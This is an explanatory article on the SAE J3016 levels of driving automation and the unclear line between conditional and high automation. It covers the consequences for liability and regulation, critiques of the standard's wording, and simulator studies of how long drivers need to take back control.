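# The unclear boundary between conditional and full driving automation, and its consequences for liability and oversight

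## The levels of driving automation and the legal terms

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do part or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. It ranges from adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, to taxis that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Regulators and carmakers commonly sort this range into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard also known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers, published the first edition in 2014.

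Vehicles at most of the levels are already on public roads. Carmakers brought Level 2 systems to ordinary buyers in the mid-2010s and the first Level 3 car in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Level 4 taxis run in several American cities, including Atlanta, Austin and Phoenix, but nobody sells a Level 5 vehicle.

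The levels are distinct by definition but can be hard to apply to a particular car or crash. A regulator deciding whether a car may go on sale and a court deciding who pays for a crash both need to know whether a person or a machine had the job of driving, and at Level 3 that job can pass from one to the other within seconds.

### The vocabulary of the standard

The *driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of driving. SAE International divides it into six parts: steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and classifying what is on the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel, so a passenger who types an address into a driverless taxi's app has done none of the driving. *Driver assistance* does part of the driving task while a human driver supervises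 at all times. An *automated driving system* does the whole driving task while it is switched on.

Every system on sale works only within its *operating domain*, which is the set of conditions its designers built it for, such as roads, speeds, weather and time of day. SAE International's examples include a system for slow motorway traffic in fair weather with good lane markings, and a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. All the conditions have to hold at once, though a system may tolerate a brief lapse in one of them. For example, a system that needs visible lane lines may follow the car in front through a short faded stretch, and stop operating only when the lines stay hidden for longer.

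An automated driving system may be unable to continue because something in the system or the vehicle fails, or because the car is about to leave the operating domain. At Level 3 the system then issues a *takeover request*, a signal that a person must promptly resume driving. The *fallback user* is the person who must be ready for that signal. SAE International expects this person to be qualified to drive, able to drive and "receptive". A receptive person notices and responds to a signal, as people do with a fire alarm, but need not watch the road. The fallback user should also react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even if no request comes. After a takeover request the system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds. The *takeover period* runs from the request until the person is driving again or the car has stopped.

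The *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. It may mean stopping in the lane, pulling over to the hard shoulder or returning to a depot, depending on what has failed and where the vehicle is.

### The six levels

The table shows who does what at each level. The typical features in the last column come from SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart for the public.

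| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Who acts when the system cannot continue | Operating domain | Typical feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Automatic emergency braking, blind spot warning |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
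| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | Fallback user | Limited | Traffic jam system |
| 4 | High automation | System | System | System | Limited | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | As Level 4, but everywhere and in all conditions |

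Automatic emergency braking is classed as Level 0 because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's job. SAE International calls Level 1 "driver assistance", but the term is often used for Level 2 as well. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, calls Level 2 "additional driver assistance" in its *Levels of Automation*.

At Levels 3, 4 and 5, the system does the same driving while it is on. If it cannot continue, a person must act at Level 3, while the system itself must act at Levels 4 and 5. The operating domain is limited at Levels 3 and 4 but not at Level 5. NHTSA says that at Level 3 "you must be available to take over upon request", while at Levels 4 and 5 "you ride".

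A Level 4 car may still alert the person in the driver's seat. For example, a system that drives only on motorways can prompt that person to take the wheel for the rest of the journey when the exit is near. If the person is asleep, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. SAE International does not count the prompt as a takeover request because safety does not depend on anyone answering it. At Level 5, "unlimited" means that the car can drive anywhere, within its region of the world, that a typically skilled human could reasonably drive, so a white-out snowstorm might still stop it.

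Levels 3 and 4 differ in what a human has to do, so the line between them matters far more to a court assigning blame than the line between Levels 4 and 5, which differ in where the car can go.

Strictly, a level describes a feature in use, and "a Level 3 car" is shorthand for a car that has a Level 3 feature. The same car may offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic jam system and Level 4 valet parking, and the driver can switch them all off and drive at Level 0. An investigator who knows the model of a crashed car still has to find out which feature, if any, was running at the time.

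The level also depends on the role the designer gives the human, regardless of what the human then does. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. The manufacturer decides the role and assigns the level, which is a source of several disputes over the standard's wording. Because the level only describes what the person in the seat was supposed to do, other evidence is needed to establish what they actually did.

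### Two examples from the standard

In SAE International's example of a Level 3 takeover, an automated driving system is driving a car through a traffic jam on a motorway, and the person in the driver's seat is the fallback user. The car reaches a crash scene that the system cannot handle. The system issues a takeover request and keeps driving until the person takes over the whole driving task and steers around the crash. The car never enters a minimal risk condition because it does not need to stop.

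The person in this story drove to the motorway, became the fallback user when they switched the system on, and became the driver again when they took the wheel. If the car had hit somebody during the takeover period, a second before the person's hands reached the wheel, the system would still have been performing the driving task under the technical definitions. But the person would already have received a request to take over and been expected to act on it, so the person and whoever is responsible for the system could each blame the other.

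In the simpler Level 4 example, a driverless vehicle is operating within a mapped area of a city centre when a failure leaves it unable to drive normally. It turns on its hazard lights, moves to the side of the road, parks, and then calls for emergency assistance. Nobody receives a takeover request, and anyone on board is a passenger throughout. Human error may still have contributed, since someone who was not on board had to check that the vehicle was fit for service before sending it out.

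### The legal terms

SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal, and cautions that words such as "driver" and "operate" may have different meanings in law. No international body has written a legal counterpart to the six levels. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on liability for crashes of self-driving cars, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes, so liability depends on state law and on older doctrines that courts developed for human drivers and ordinary products.

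**Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone else. According to a legal digest on driverless vehicles from the National Academies Press, an injured person in an American court must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the harm would not have happened otherwise, that harm of this kind was foreseeable, and that there was real damage. The defendant can reply that the injured person was careless too, which may reduce the award or defeat the claim. With conventional cars hardly anyone disputes the duty, because whoever operates a vehicle owes reasonable care to others on the road. With an automated car, the duty depends on who was driving, since a person who had handed over to the system may have owed only a readiness to take over, or nothing at all. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on legal rules for autonomous vehicles, would limit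 the user's liability at Levels 4 and 5 to cases where the car has gone beyond its operating domain or the user has asked the system to disengage. The first exception fits poorly with SAE International's definitions, under which a Level 4 system must itself bring the car to a safe stop as it leaves the domain.

Under **product liability**, a manufacturer is responsible for harm caused by a defective product. In most American states the injured person must show that the product had a defect, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The National Academies Press digest distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly assembled sensor. A design defect is a flaw in the intended design itself. Most states test for it mainly by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk; some also ask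 whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions, which is especially important for a system that relies on a person to take over. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that swerves to avoid a phantom obstacle and hits another vehicle. Because the system was driving, the natural claim is against the manufacturer. If a person had been supervising, the manufacturer could argue that the person should have corrected the swerve. In one case, a motorcyclist struck by a self-driving test vehicle sued General Motors, and the parties disputed how to divide responsibility between the safety driver and the system.

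**An owner's strict liability** is a duty to pay for harm that a vehicle causes, whether or not the owner did anything wrong. German law, for instance, places such a duty on the person who keeps the car. This helps victims of crashes involving automated vehicles, because they can collect without first proving what the software or the person in the seat was doing. Who was driving becomes relevant again when the owner's insurer has paid and wants to recover the money from a careless driver or from the maker of a defective system.

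**Criminal fault** is harder to shift from one party to another. Prosecutors generally have to prove both a prohibited act and a blameworthy state of mind, such as recklessness or gross carelessness, to a higher standard than civil claimants must meet. What a driver knew and ignored can matter. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a fatal Tesla crash before which the driver had disregarded seven visual warnings. But offences such as careless or dangerous driving require a person to have been driving. If the automated driving system was driving, the person in the seat may not have committed the act, and software has no state of mind for a court to judge. The prosecutor would then have to argue that the person wrongly ignored a takeover request, or that people at the company were at fault long before the trip began.

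Under **type approval**, which European countries use, a manufacturer may not sell a vehicle until an authority has approved its design. The question of who will be driving therefore arises before any crash, because the authority needs the answer to know what to test. For a Level 3 system, it must examine whether takeover requests are clear and early enough, and whether the car can detect that a fallback user is there to receive them. For a Level 4 system, the takeover matters much less, and the authority needs evidence that the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without help.

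**Self-certification** is the American alternative to type approval. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the agency does not approve vehicles before sale. The manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, must use "reasonable care" in doing so, and risks civil penalties for violations. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents American carmakers, describes this system as trusting first and verifying later, the reverse of type approval, since NHTSA can take any new car from a dealer's lot and test it.

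What a manufacturer has to certify still depends on who drives, because the federal standards were written for human drivers. NHTSA is now rewriting some of them. In March 2026 it proposed relaxing its windscreen wiper and defroster rules for vehicles without manual controls. Those rules exist to give "a person driving the vehicle" a clear view. The agency later announced, in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, a proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. Neither change helps with a Level 3 car, because its fallback user needs the pedals and the view. The braking standard covers whether a car can stop on command, but not whether an automated system will brake at the right time. NHTSA is still developing standards for how well automated systems drive in real traffic. Until it finishes,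 its main tools against a system that drives badly are defect investigations and recalls, which it can use once the cars are on the road.

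## The SAE standard's definitions of Levels 3, 4 and 5

Levels 3 and 4 differ in who must act when an automated driving system cannot continue. Applying that difference to a real car depends on how SAE International has worded a few terms, above all "minimal risk condition". Critics have found gaps in the wording that a manufacturer, regulator or court would have to fill.

### The wording from 2014 to 2026

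The first edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving Systems* (2014), was an information report about conditional, high and full automation. It described the lower levels only for reference, without fully defining them. In September 2016 SAE turned the report into a recommended practice with detailed definitions of all six levels. The new version kept the 2014 level names, numbers and functional distinctions, but largely replaced "driving mode", such as high-speed cruising or a low-speed traffic jam, with the operating domain.

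SAE International uses *fallback* to mean the response when something fails or the car leaves its operating domain. The standard's 2016 edition defined the roles of person and system by what each does in the driving task. The June 2018 edition expanded this to the driving task "and/or" the fallback. This matters because Level 3 and Level 4 systems perform the same driving task and differ only in the fallback.

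The April 2021 edition, which SAE International prepared with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), addressed the line between Levels 3 and 4 more directly. It now expressly allows a Level 3 system to perform some fallbacks itself. Such a system might pull onto the shoulder if there is a clear one, and otherwise rely on the person in the driver's seat. It remains at Level 3 because it cannot guarantee a minimal risk condition in every case within its operating domain. A Level 4 car may also alert the person in the driver's seat, provided that safety does not depend on a response.

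The table compares the wording of 2016 and 2021.

| Term | September 2016 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk condition | A condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed | The same, but "stable, stopped" |
| Takeover request | A notice from an automated driving system to a driver | An alert from a Level 3 system to a fallback user |
| Level 4 | Nobody expects a user to respond to a takeover request | Nobody expects a user to need to intervene |
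| Alerts at Level 4 | The system may issue a takeover request | The system may prompt a passenger to resume driving |
| Stopping in the lane after an unanswered request at Level 3 | No defined term | A "failure mitigation strategy", performed by the vehicle and not by the automated driving system |

SAE International issued a new edition of the standard on 20 September 2026, with new one-line descriptors for the levels. At Level 3, a person must drive "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". At Level 4, human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk", and Level 5 covers "all conditions in which humans can drive". SAE International warns that the descriptors are not the definitions, and adds that the document is not a safety standard. The descriptors express the purpose of Level 4 more clearly than the old name "high driving automation" did, but they do not specify what kind of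 stop a Level 4 car must make, which was the main dispute over the 2021 edition.

### How Level 3 could disappear

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar whose work the standard lists among its references, sets out the problem in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. He starts from the standard's note that the minimal risk condition at Levels 4 and 5 varies with the circumstances and may be only a stop in the car's current path.

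Suppose a minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can reach in its current circumstances. If a system can only stop in its lane, then stopping there is its minimal risk condition. Any system that reliably stops the car without help would therefore reliably reach a minimal risk condition, and so meet the definition of Level 4. This would include the classic example of Level 3, a car that stops when nobody answers its takeover request but does not consistently move to the shoulder, so no systems would remain at Level 3.

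A motorway system might have sensors too poor for it to change lanes safely, so it stops in the middle lane with its hazard lights on when the fallback user doesn't respond. Under the circular reading, its manufacturer could call it Level 4 because stopping there is the best the system can do, so the poor design would make the higher level easier to claim.

One of the 2021 edition's two partial answers is the rule that a system is still Level 3 if it reaches a minimal risk condition only some of the time. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, gave an example in an interview with SAE International. A Level 3 car might detect a failure and pull onto the shoulder, but it cannot guarantee to do so if the failure happens on a bridge with no shoulder. The example assumes that stopping in the lane on the bridge would not count as a minimal risk condition. But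 the same edition allows a Level 4 car's minimal risk condition to be a stop in its current path, so a manufacturer could argue that a car that stopped on the bridge had reached one too.

The other answer is the failure mitigation strategy. If a fallback user leaves a takeover request unanswered for a prolonged time, the vehicle may bring itself to a controlled stop in its path, but SAE International does not count that stop as the automated driving system's own fallback. The same stop in a live lane can therefore be a minimal risk condition at Level 4 and a failure mitigation strategy at Level 3. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for more than 25 years, calls this kind of labelling "splitting wording hairs". The label distinguishes the levels only for someone who already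 knows which level the manufacturer has claimed.

### Smith's repair

Smith proposes splitting the minimal risk condition in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the state the car can reach given every constraint, including those of the automated driving system. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state the car should reach given the constraints of the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring any weakness in the automated driving system. He works through three cases, in each of which a Level 4 car stops in a lane of traffic, turns on its hazard lights and calls for help.

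In one case, the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder. Even a perfectly functioning system could do no better than stop in the lane, so the attainable and expected conditions are the same, and the system has performed as it should.

In another example, a blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable for automated and conventional vehicles alike. This time the problem is the road rather than the car, but the result is the same. The system stops in its lane, which is the most anyone could expect.

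In the last case, the car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. The shoulder may be open and the car can still steer and brake, but the system can no longer detect whether the way across is clear. Stopping in the lane may well be the safest option left, so it is the attainable condition. The expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, because a working system would have reached it. The system has failed, even though a driver coming up behind would see the same stationary car as in the other two cases.

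For Smith, an occasional failure of this kind may be acceptable, but it is still a failure. A human driver blinded in a collision with a deer might also stop in the lane, but engineers design automated systems to cope with lost sensors and faulty software, which they can't do with people. In a product liability case, this would separate the question of whether the system failed from whether its design was defective. A system that stopped in the lane after hitting a deer would have failed, while the finding on its design might depend on whether a reasonable manufacturer would have fitted spare sensors.

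The repair also restores the distinction between Levels 3 and 4. The expected condition is at least a stop outside the active lanes, unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. Poor system design does not lower this minimum. If a car's main power supply fails and it has no adequate backup, the same minimum applies and the car fails to meet it. By labeling a feature Level 4 rather than Level 3, a developer promises that the system will reliably reach the expected condition. Without that promise, the car needs a fallback user.

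In these terms, whether a stop on Wendling's bridge is good enough depends as much on what failed as on where the car stopped. If the engine dies halfway across, a stop in the lane is all that anyone can expect. If a sensor belonging to the automated driving system fails, a stop in the lane falls short, because a working system could have driven on to the shoulder beyond the bridge.

Smith admits that the "big disadvantage" is having to say where the automated driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. He asks whether a brake actuator, the part that physically applies the brakes, belongs to the system, and whether the answer changes if an ordinary car would have the same part. The question is even harder for a vehicle designed around automation, with all its systems closely integrated. SAE International acknowledges that an automated driving system may share processors and software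 with other parts of the car.

The deer strike shows why the distinction between the automated driving system and the rest of the vehicle could matter. Suppose the broken sensor was a radar that also served the car's ordinary emergency braking. If the radar counts as part of the automated driving system, the system failed. If it counts as part of the rest of the vehicle, the stop in the lane was all that anyone could expect. A manufacturer would therefore have a reason to count shared parts as belonging to the rest of the vehicle. Smith replies that the standard already depends on the same distinction, since it assigns failure mitigation to the vehicle and the fallback to the system. That is a fair answer to defenders of the 2021 wording, but it doesn't help an investigator classify the radar.

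### How much warning is enough

Smith wants to keep Level 3, and compares deleting it from the standard to deleting a controversial word from a dictionary. Others doubt that the level gives a person a workable job. *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2018), by Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who study how people work with automation, deals only with Level 3 and analyses options for improving it. The difficulty they address comes from the definition itself, under which the system performs the complete driving task only within limits, and a person must be ready to take over when it reaches them.

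SAE International gives no figure for how ready that person must be. In 2016 it wrote that a takeover request should leave sufficient time for "a typical person" to respond appropriately. The 2021 edition calls for a "timely" request and for a system that can go on driving for "at least several seconds" after issuing it. A typical person who looks up from a film in slow traffic may need far less time than one who looks up at 120 kilometres per hour beside a lorry. Experiments that have measured takeover times can help in choosing a figure.

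Koopman interprets the standard as requiring a few seconds' warning of a system failure, without requiring the system to keep control until the person can drive. This interpretation gives little weight to the word "timely", but a manufacturer could plausibly claim to have met the standard with a warning that many drivers would find too short. Koopman notes that even the 10 seconds in the international rules for low-speed lane-keeping systems would not be enough in complex situations at higher speeds.

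The Autopian's *Level 3 Autonomy Is Confusing Garbage* quotes an unnamed engineer at a large carmaker, who gave rough estimates of how much warning a system can provide. If the lane markings vanish, most systems can project the lane 50 to 120 metres ahead, which allows about three seconds of safe driving. Satellite positioning and the car in front can extend that to as much as 30 seconds. These are one person's estimates, but they suggest that the available warning depends on what has gone wrong, so a single minimum warning time would suit some failures and not others.

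Both figures apply only if the system detects its own difficulty. If it fails to detect a stationary lorry, it will not issue a request. Koopman points out that while the system is working normally, the person at Level 3 has no duty to spot objects it has missed, contrary to a common misconception. A court that followed the technical definitions would therefore attribute the resulting crash to the system's driving, regardless of the length of the takeover period.

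### Failures that come without a request

Even without a prompt, the fallback user has to notice what SAE International calls "evident" failures of the vehicle. The main example is a burst tyre in the 2021 edition and a broken tie rod, a part of the steering, in the 2016 edition. In both cases the car pulls hard to one side, and the person feels it. SAE International does not expect the person to notice if the glass falls out of the left wing mirror on a free-flowing motorway, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect how the system drives.

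Many failures are less serious than a burst tyre but more serious than a missing mirror. SAE International gives the example of a faulty brake that makes a car pull slightly to the left in stop-and-go traffic. At Level 2, the driver notices the drift and corrects it or switches the feature off. At Level 4, the system recognises the drift, corrects it and brings the car to a minimal risk condition. SAE gives no Level 3 version of the example, and one would be hard to write. At that level, the standard leaves monitoring the vehicle's condition partly to a person who may not notice a slight pull, because they have no hands on the wheel and no duty to watch the road.

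Koopman objects that a failure an engineer would call evident may mean nothing to an ordinary driver. He has seen people drive on with smoke pouring from the back of the car, or with a completely flat tyre. Someone engrossed in a video game is even less likely to notice. Even a person who felt a wheel come off in fast rush-hour traffic would almost certainly not have time to grab the steering wheel and work out what was happening before the car hit the one next to it.

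The requirement is even stranger when the fallback user is not in the car. The 2016 edition already allowed a remote fallback user at Level 3. The 2021 edition also allowed a Level 3 vehicle designed to make all its trips without a driver or fallback user on board, provided that the remote user can perceive the same evident failures. A remote user could feel a burst tyre only if the manufacturer had built something to convey the sensation.

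Koopman sees several ways to make a Level 3 car acceptably safe, all of which go beyond the standard's minimum. The manufacturer could monitor the fallback user closely enough to ensure they can react, although this is harder than at Level 2 because the person has even less to do. SAE International calls such monitoring useful but does not require it. The manufacturer could instead limit the system to conditions where stopping in the lane is tolerable, such as slow traffic jams. The car would then have to detect every failure that affects driving and stop by itself each time, even if the person has fallen asleep.

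The remaining possibility is a car that always reaches a minimal risk condition, whatever goes wrong and whether or not anybody responds. Koopman observes that such a car is Level 4 by definition. He thus makes Smith's point from the engineering side. The more a manufacturer protects people against an inattentive fallback user, the closer its Level 3 car comes to Level 4. Whether the car is Level 4 depends on which stops count as reaching a minimal risk condition.

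### Prompts for safety and prompts for the journey

Under the 2016 edition, both Level 3 and Level 4 systems could issue a takeover request, so the person in the seat could not tell the level from the request. The 2021 edition reserves the term "takeover request" for Level 3, and a Level 4 car only "prompts" a passenger. According to *Driving Automation Definitions* on Smith's website, people must drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety" at Level 3, but "in order to reach your destination" at Level 4, if the car has controls.

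The distinction is sound in principle, but the same chime and flashing steering-wheel symbol could serve for either kind of prompt. Which kind the person has received depends on what would happen if they ignored it. For example, two cars might sound the chime as they approach the end of the motorway section their systems can handle, and both people might stay asleep. If one car leaves the motorway and parks, its prompt concerned only the journey. If the other stops in the nearside lane, whether that person needed to drive for safety depends again on whether a stop in a traffic lane is good enough.

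A parked car can also be in danger. Koopman describes a hypothetical system that would qualify as Level 4 even though it pulled over every kilometre and waited for someone to drive it back up to speed. He adds that emergency workers know a breakdown lane is not necessarily a safe place to wait for a driver to wake from a nap. A prompt that is officially about completing the journey may still affect how long passengers sit beside fast traffic. For them, the difference between safety and convenience is a matter of degree, although the standard sharply separates the two.

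### The human benchmark for Level 5

In 2016 SAE International said that a Level 5 car could not be restricted by design to certain weather, times of day or places, but could wait out conditions that no driver could manage, such as flooded roads and glare ice. Level 5 is thus defined by the conditions a human driver can manage, and the 2026 descriptor keeps that benchmark.

Suppose a driverless car pulls over in heavy snow. If a typically skilled person could have driven on, and the car stopped because of its design, it is Level 4. If no such person could have driven on, the car could still be Level 5. The same behaviour can therefore fit either level, depending on a difficult judgement about what human drivers can do. A driver in northern Sweden, on winter tyres, routinely manages roads that a driver from Madrid could not. People also drive in conditions where they should have stayed at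 home, so "can drive" could mean either that they usually arrive or that a careful person would set out.

SAE International has changed its example of a driverless Level 5 vehicle. In 2016 the vehicle could use all roads that a human driver can navigate, but by 2021 the example covered only "all mapped roads in the US" that a human can navigate. A person can drive on a new road that is not yet on any map, so the later example appears to include a small limit of the kind that defines Level 4.

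A claim of Level 5 is also difficult to prove. No finite programme of tests could cover everything that human drivers manage, and the claim fails if there is one ordinary road or one kind of weather that a person can handle and the car cannot. SAE International has acknowledged that the system's role and the conditions in which it works are two separate scales, which it merged into one set of levels for simplicity. Level 5 is the far end of the scale of conditions, and in practice it may be more of an ambition than a category that an authority could certify.

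Neither Level 4 nor Level 5 requires anyone on board to be ready to drive. The human benchmark in the Level 5 definition would therefore matter mainly to a buyer whose car could not drive everywhere, although they had paid for one that could, or to a regulator deciding whether to allow a car with no steering wheel on every road in the country.

### Levels set by the manufacturer's intent

Watching an automated car drive may not reveal its level. SAE International writes that the information needed to classify a feature "cannot be empirically derived". The manufacturer determines the roles of the person and the system through the feature's design and the instructions it gives the user.

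General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, is a hands-free motorway system that steers, accelerates and brakes, and may look like automated driving to a passenger. Wendling told SAE International that it is Level 2, because it does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. The driver must keep watching the road, and a camera checks that they do. She rejected the industry's label "Level 2-plus" for such systems, saying there are "no in-betweens". A feature that performs the whole driving task but needs a person to watch for its mistakes is not an automated driving system.

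Her rule works well against exaggeration, because evidence can refute a company's claim to Level 3 if its system still needs constant supervision. Wendling expects legal liability and scrutiny from competitors to deter such claims. Neither does much to deter a claim that is too low. SAE International describes the elements of each level as minimum capabilities, so a very capable system can still carry a low level if its maker assigns supervision to the driver. Competitors have little to expose in that choice, and a company has a strong reason to make it if it wants the driver to remain answerable for crashes.

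Smith would like a later edition to distinguish a feature's aspirational level from its functional level, a difference he says is legally significant. A prototype that its makers intend to drive alone, but that still needs a person watching for errors, would have a high aspirational level and a low functional one. The distinction would give a court a way to ask what the person in the seat actually had to do. It would also require somebody other than the manufacturer to judge how well the system works, and the standard classifies features without that evidence.

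Koopman argues in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021) that the levels are confusing largely because they take an engineer's view of the car. He proposes modes that start from the person instead, sorting vehicles by who is responsible for driving, for driving safety and for other safety matters. In *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), he adds that any scheme meant for consumers should be clear from a single picture, and he thinks the SAE levels fail that test. Wendling partly agrees, as her committee tried to draw a picture showing who watches the road and reacts, and gave up. Koopman's modes would make drivers' duties clearer, though a manufacturer would still decide which mode to offer.

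### The defence of the standard

Wendling answers critics by describing the standard as a convention for engineers. She said it "could be other than it is", but that it is comprehensive and coherent, and that without it people would lack the vocabulary to argue about it. SAE International similarly states in the document that the levels are descriptive and technical, that compliance is voluntary, and that the text imposes no requirements on vehicles. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) adds a historical argument, tracing how successive editions changed to reflect what the field had learned. On that view, revisions such as those of 2021 are a sign that the vocabulary is serving its purpose.

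This defence answers some of the criticism. Definitions are not at fault when someone builds an unsafe car, and Koopman grants that SAE International never presented the levels as a safety standard. He mainly criticises anyone who treats a Level 3 label as evidence of safety. The defence is weaker against Smith, who asks only that the definitions distinguish one level from another. If the 2021 wording lets the same car count as Level 3 or Level 4, it is flawed as a description, whatever its legal status.

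SAE International has also encouraged the uses of the levels that cause these problems, listing "answering questions of scope when it comes to developing laws, policies, regulations, and standards" among the standard's purposes in both 2016 and 2021. A legislature that uses the levels this way gets a workable account of who is supposed to do what, but it still has to write its own rules on the length of the warning, the failures a person must notice, the places where a car may stop, and who checks the manufacturer's choice of level.

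## Experiments on how long drivers need to take back control

SAE International expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after a takeover request. Since about 2010, researchers have published a growing number of experiments on how many seconds a person needs to take over. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the simulated car drives itself. The volunteer reads, types or plays a simple game until a takeover request arrives, and the researchers record how the volunteer responds. Any rule that sets a warning time for Level 3 cars needs this kind of evidence, including UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, which sets 10 seconds.

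### Takeover time, time budget and takeover quality

*Takeover time* runs from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate use of the controls, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent. It can be much shorter than the takeover period, because a person who has pressed the brake may not yet be in control of the car.

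The *time budget* is how much warning the driver gets, measured from the takeover request to the point where the system can no longer cope, such as a broken-down lorry in the lane or the end of the operating domain. *Takeover quality* is how well the person then drives, judged by how hard they brake, how far they swerve and how close they come to hitting something. One common measure is the minimum time to collision, which is the fewest seconds the car was from an impact at any point in the manoeuvre.

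A fast response can still be a bad one, because drivers can get their hands and feet back on the controls before they understand the situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report that the time people need to get physically ready hardly changes between situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. Working out what is going on takes longer. On takeover time alone, a driver who looks up from a film and brakes hard after a second and a half, even with a lorry close behind, scores better than one who spends four seconds checking the mirrors and then changes lane smoothly.

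In 2013, Gold and colleagues gave drivers travelling at 120 km/h either 5 or 7 seconds' warning to take back control. Drivers with the shorter warning responded sooner, after an average of 2.1 seconds compared with 2.9. But short warnings tend to make drivers overreact and drive worse, so responding sooner did not make them safer. Gold and colleagues found that even drivers given 7 seconds had a weak grasp of the traffic around them.

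Measures of takeover quality also have problems. A driver can keep a large minimum time to collision by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant for passengers and may endanger the car behind. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of takeover quality and found no agreed standard, so two research teams can reach opposite conclusions about similar takeovers.

### What a hundred articles found

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of takeover time. The mean time in each study ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the average of those means was 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues at Delft University of Technology rely on this meta-analysis for the overall range of takeover times in their systematic review, which covers 100 articles published since 2010.

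Liang and colleagues compare this with 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers recorded in real cars, which took 1.14 seconds on average. They take the difference as a sign that simulator results may not apply to real driving. Another possible explanation is that people in the manufacturers' test cars were watching the road more closely than the owner of a Level 3 car would have to.

Drivers given a longer warning generally use some of the extra time, so they take over later but drive better. Heavy traffic also lengthens takeover times. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than half a second at any traffic density. Demanding tasks tend to slow drivers down, but experimental set-ups differ too much to give a reliable figure for each kind of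 task.

The evidence on whether older drivers take longer is mixed. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between younger and older drivers. In a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, older drivers needed 4.3 seconds and younger ones 3.6 when they had been reading before a less urgent takeover. The form of the request can also matter. In a 2019 experiment, people watching a video took 2.4 seconds to respond to a visual signal alone and 1.9 seconds when it came with a vibration.

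Most takeover times cluster near the fast end of the range, but some are much longer. An average doesn't show the drivers who take longest to respond, and they matter most for safety. According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), Eriksson and Stanton recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-urgent takeovers and argued that researchers should report the whole distribution. A warning timed to the mean would be too short for many of the slower drivers.

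### Drivers given 4, 7, 8 or 12 seconds

Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, ran two simulator experiments in Saarbrücken, Germany. The first varied the time budget, which is the time between the takeover request and the system giving up control, between 4, 8 and 12 seconds. Thirty-seven drivers, with an average age of about 25, travelled at 70 km/h through simulated countryside and city streets. While the car drove, they either searched a screen for a letter L among rotated Ts or pressed a button whenever a red dot appeared. The takeover request consisted of a sound and a visible countdown, and there was no hazard ahead when it came.

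With warnings of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, drivers took back control after about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds on average, which left them 1.3, 4.6 and 8.3 seconds. Drivers given 12 seconds instead of 4 therefore took only one second longer to respond and had seven more seconds left. With the 4-second warning, a driver one standard deviation slower than average had about half a second left. Drivers also felt more rushed with 4 seconds than with 12.

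But the extra seconds did not measurably change where people looked. Some participants let the whole countdown run out before taking over, perhaps because they saw no reason to hurry. The experiment does not show that drivers use the extra time from a longer warning to understand the road.

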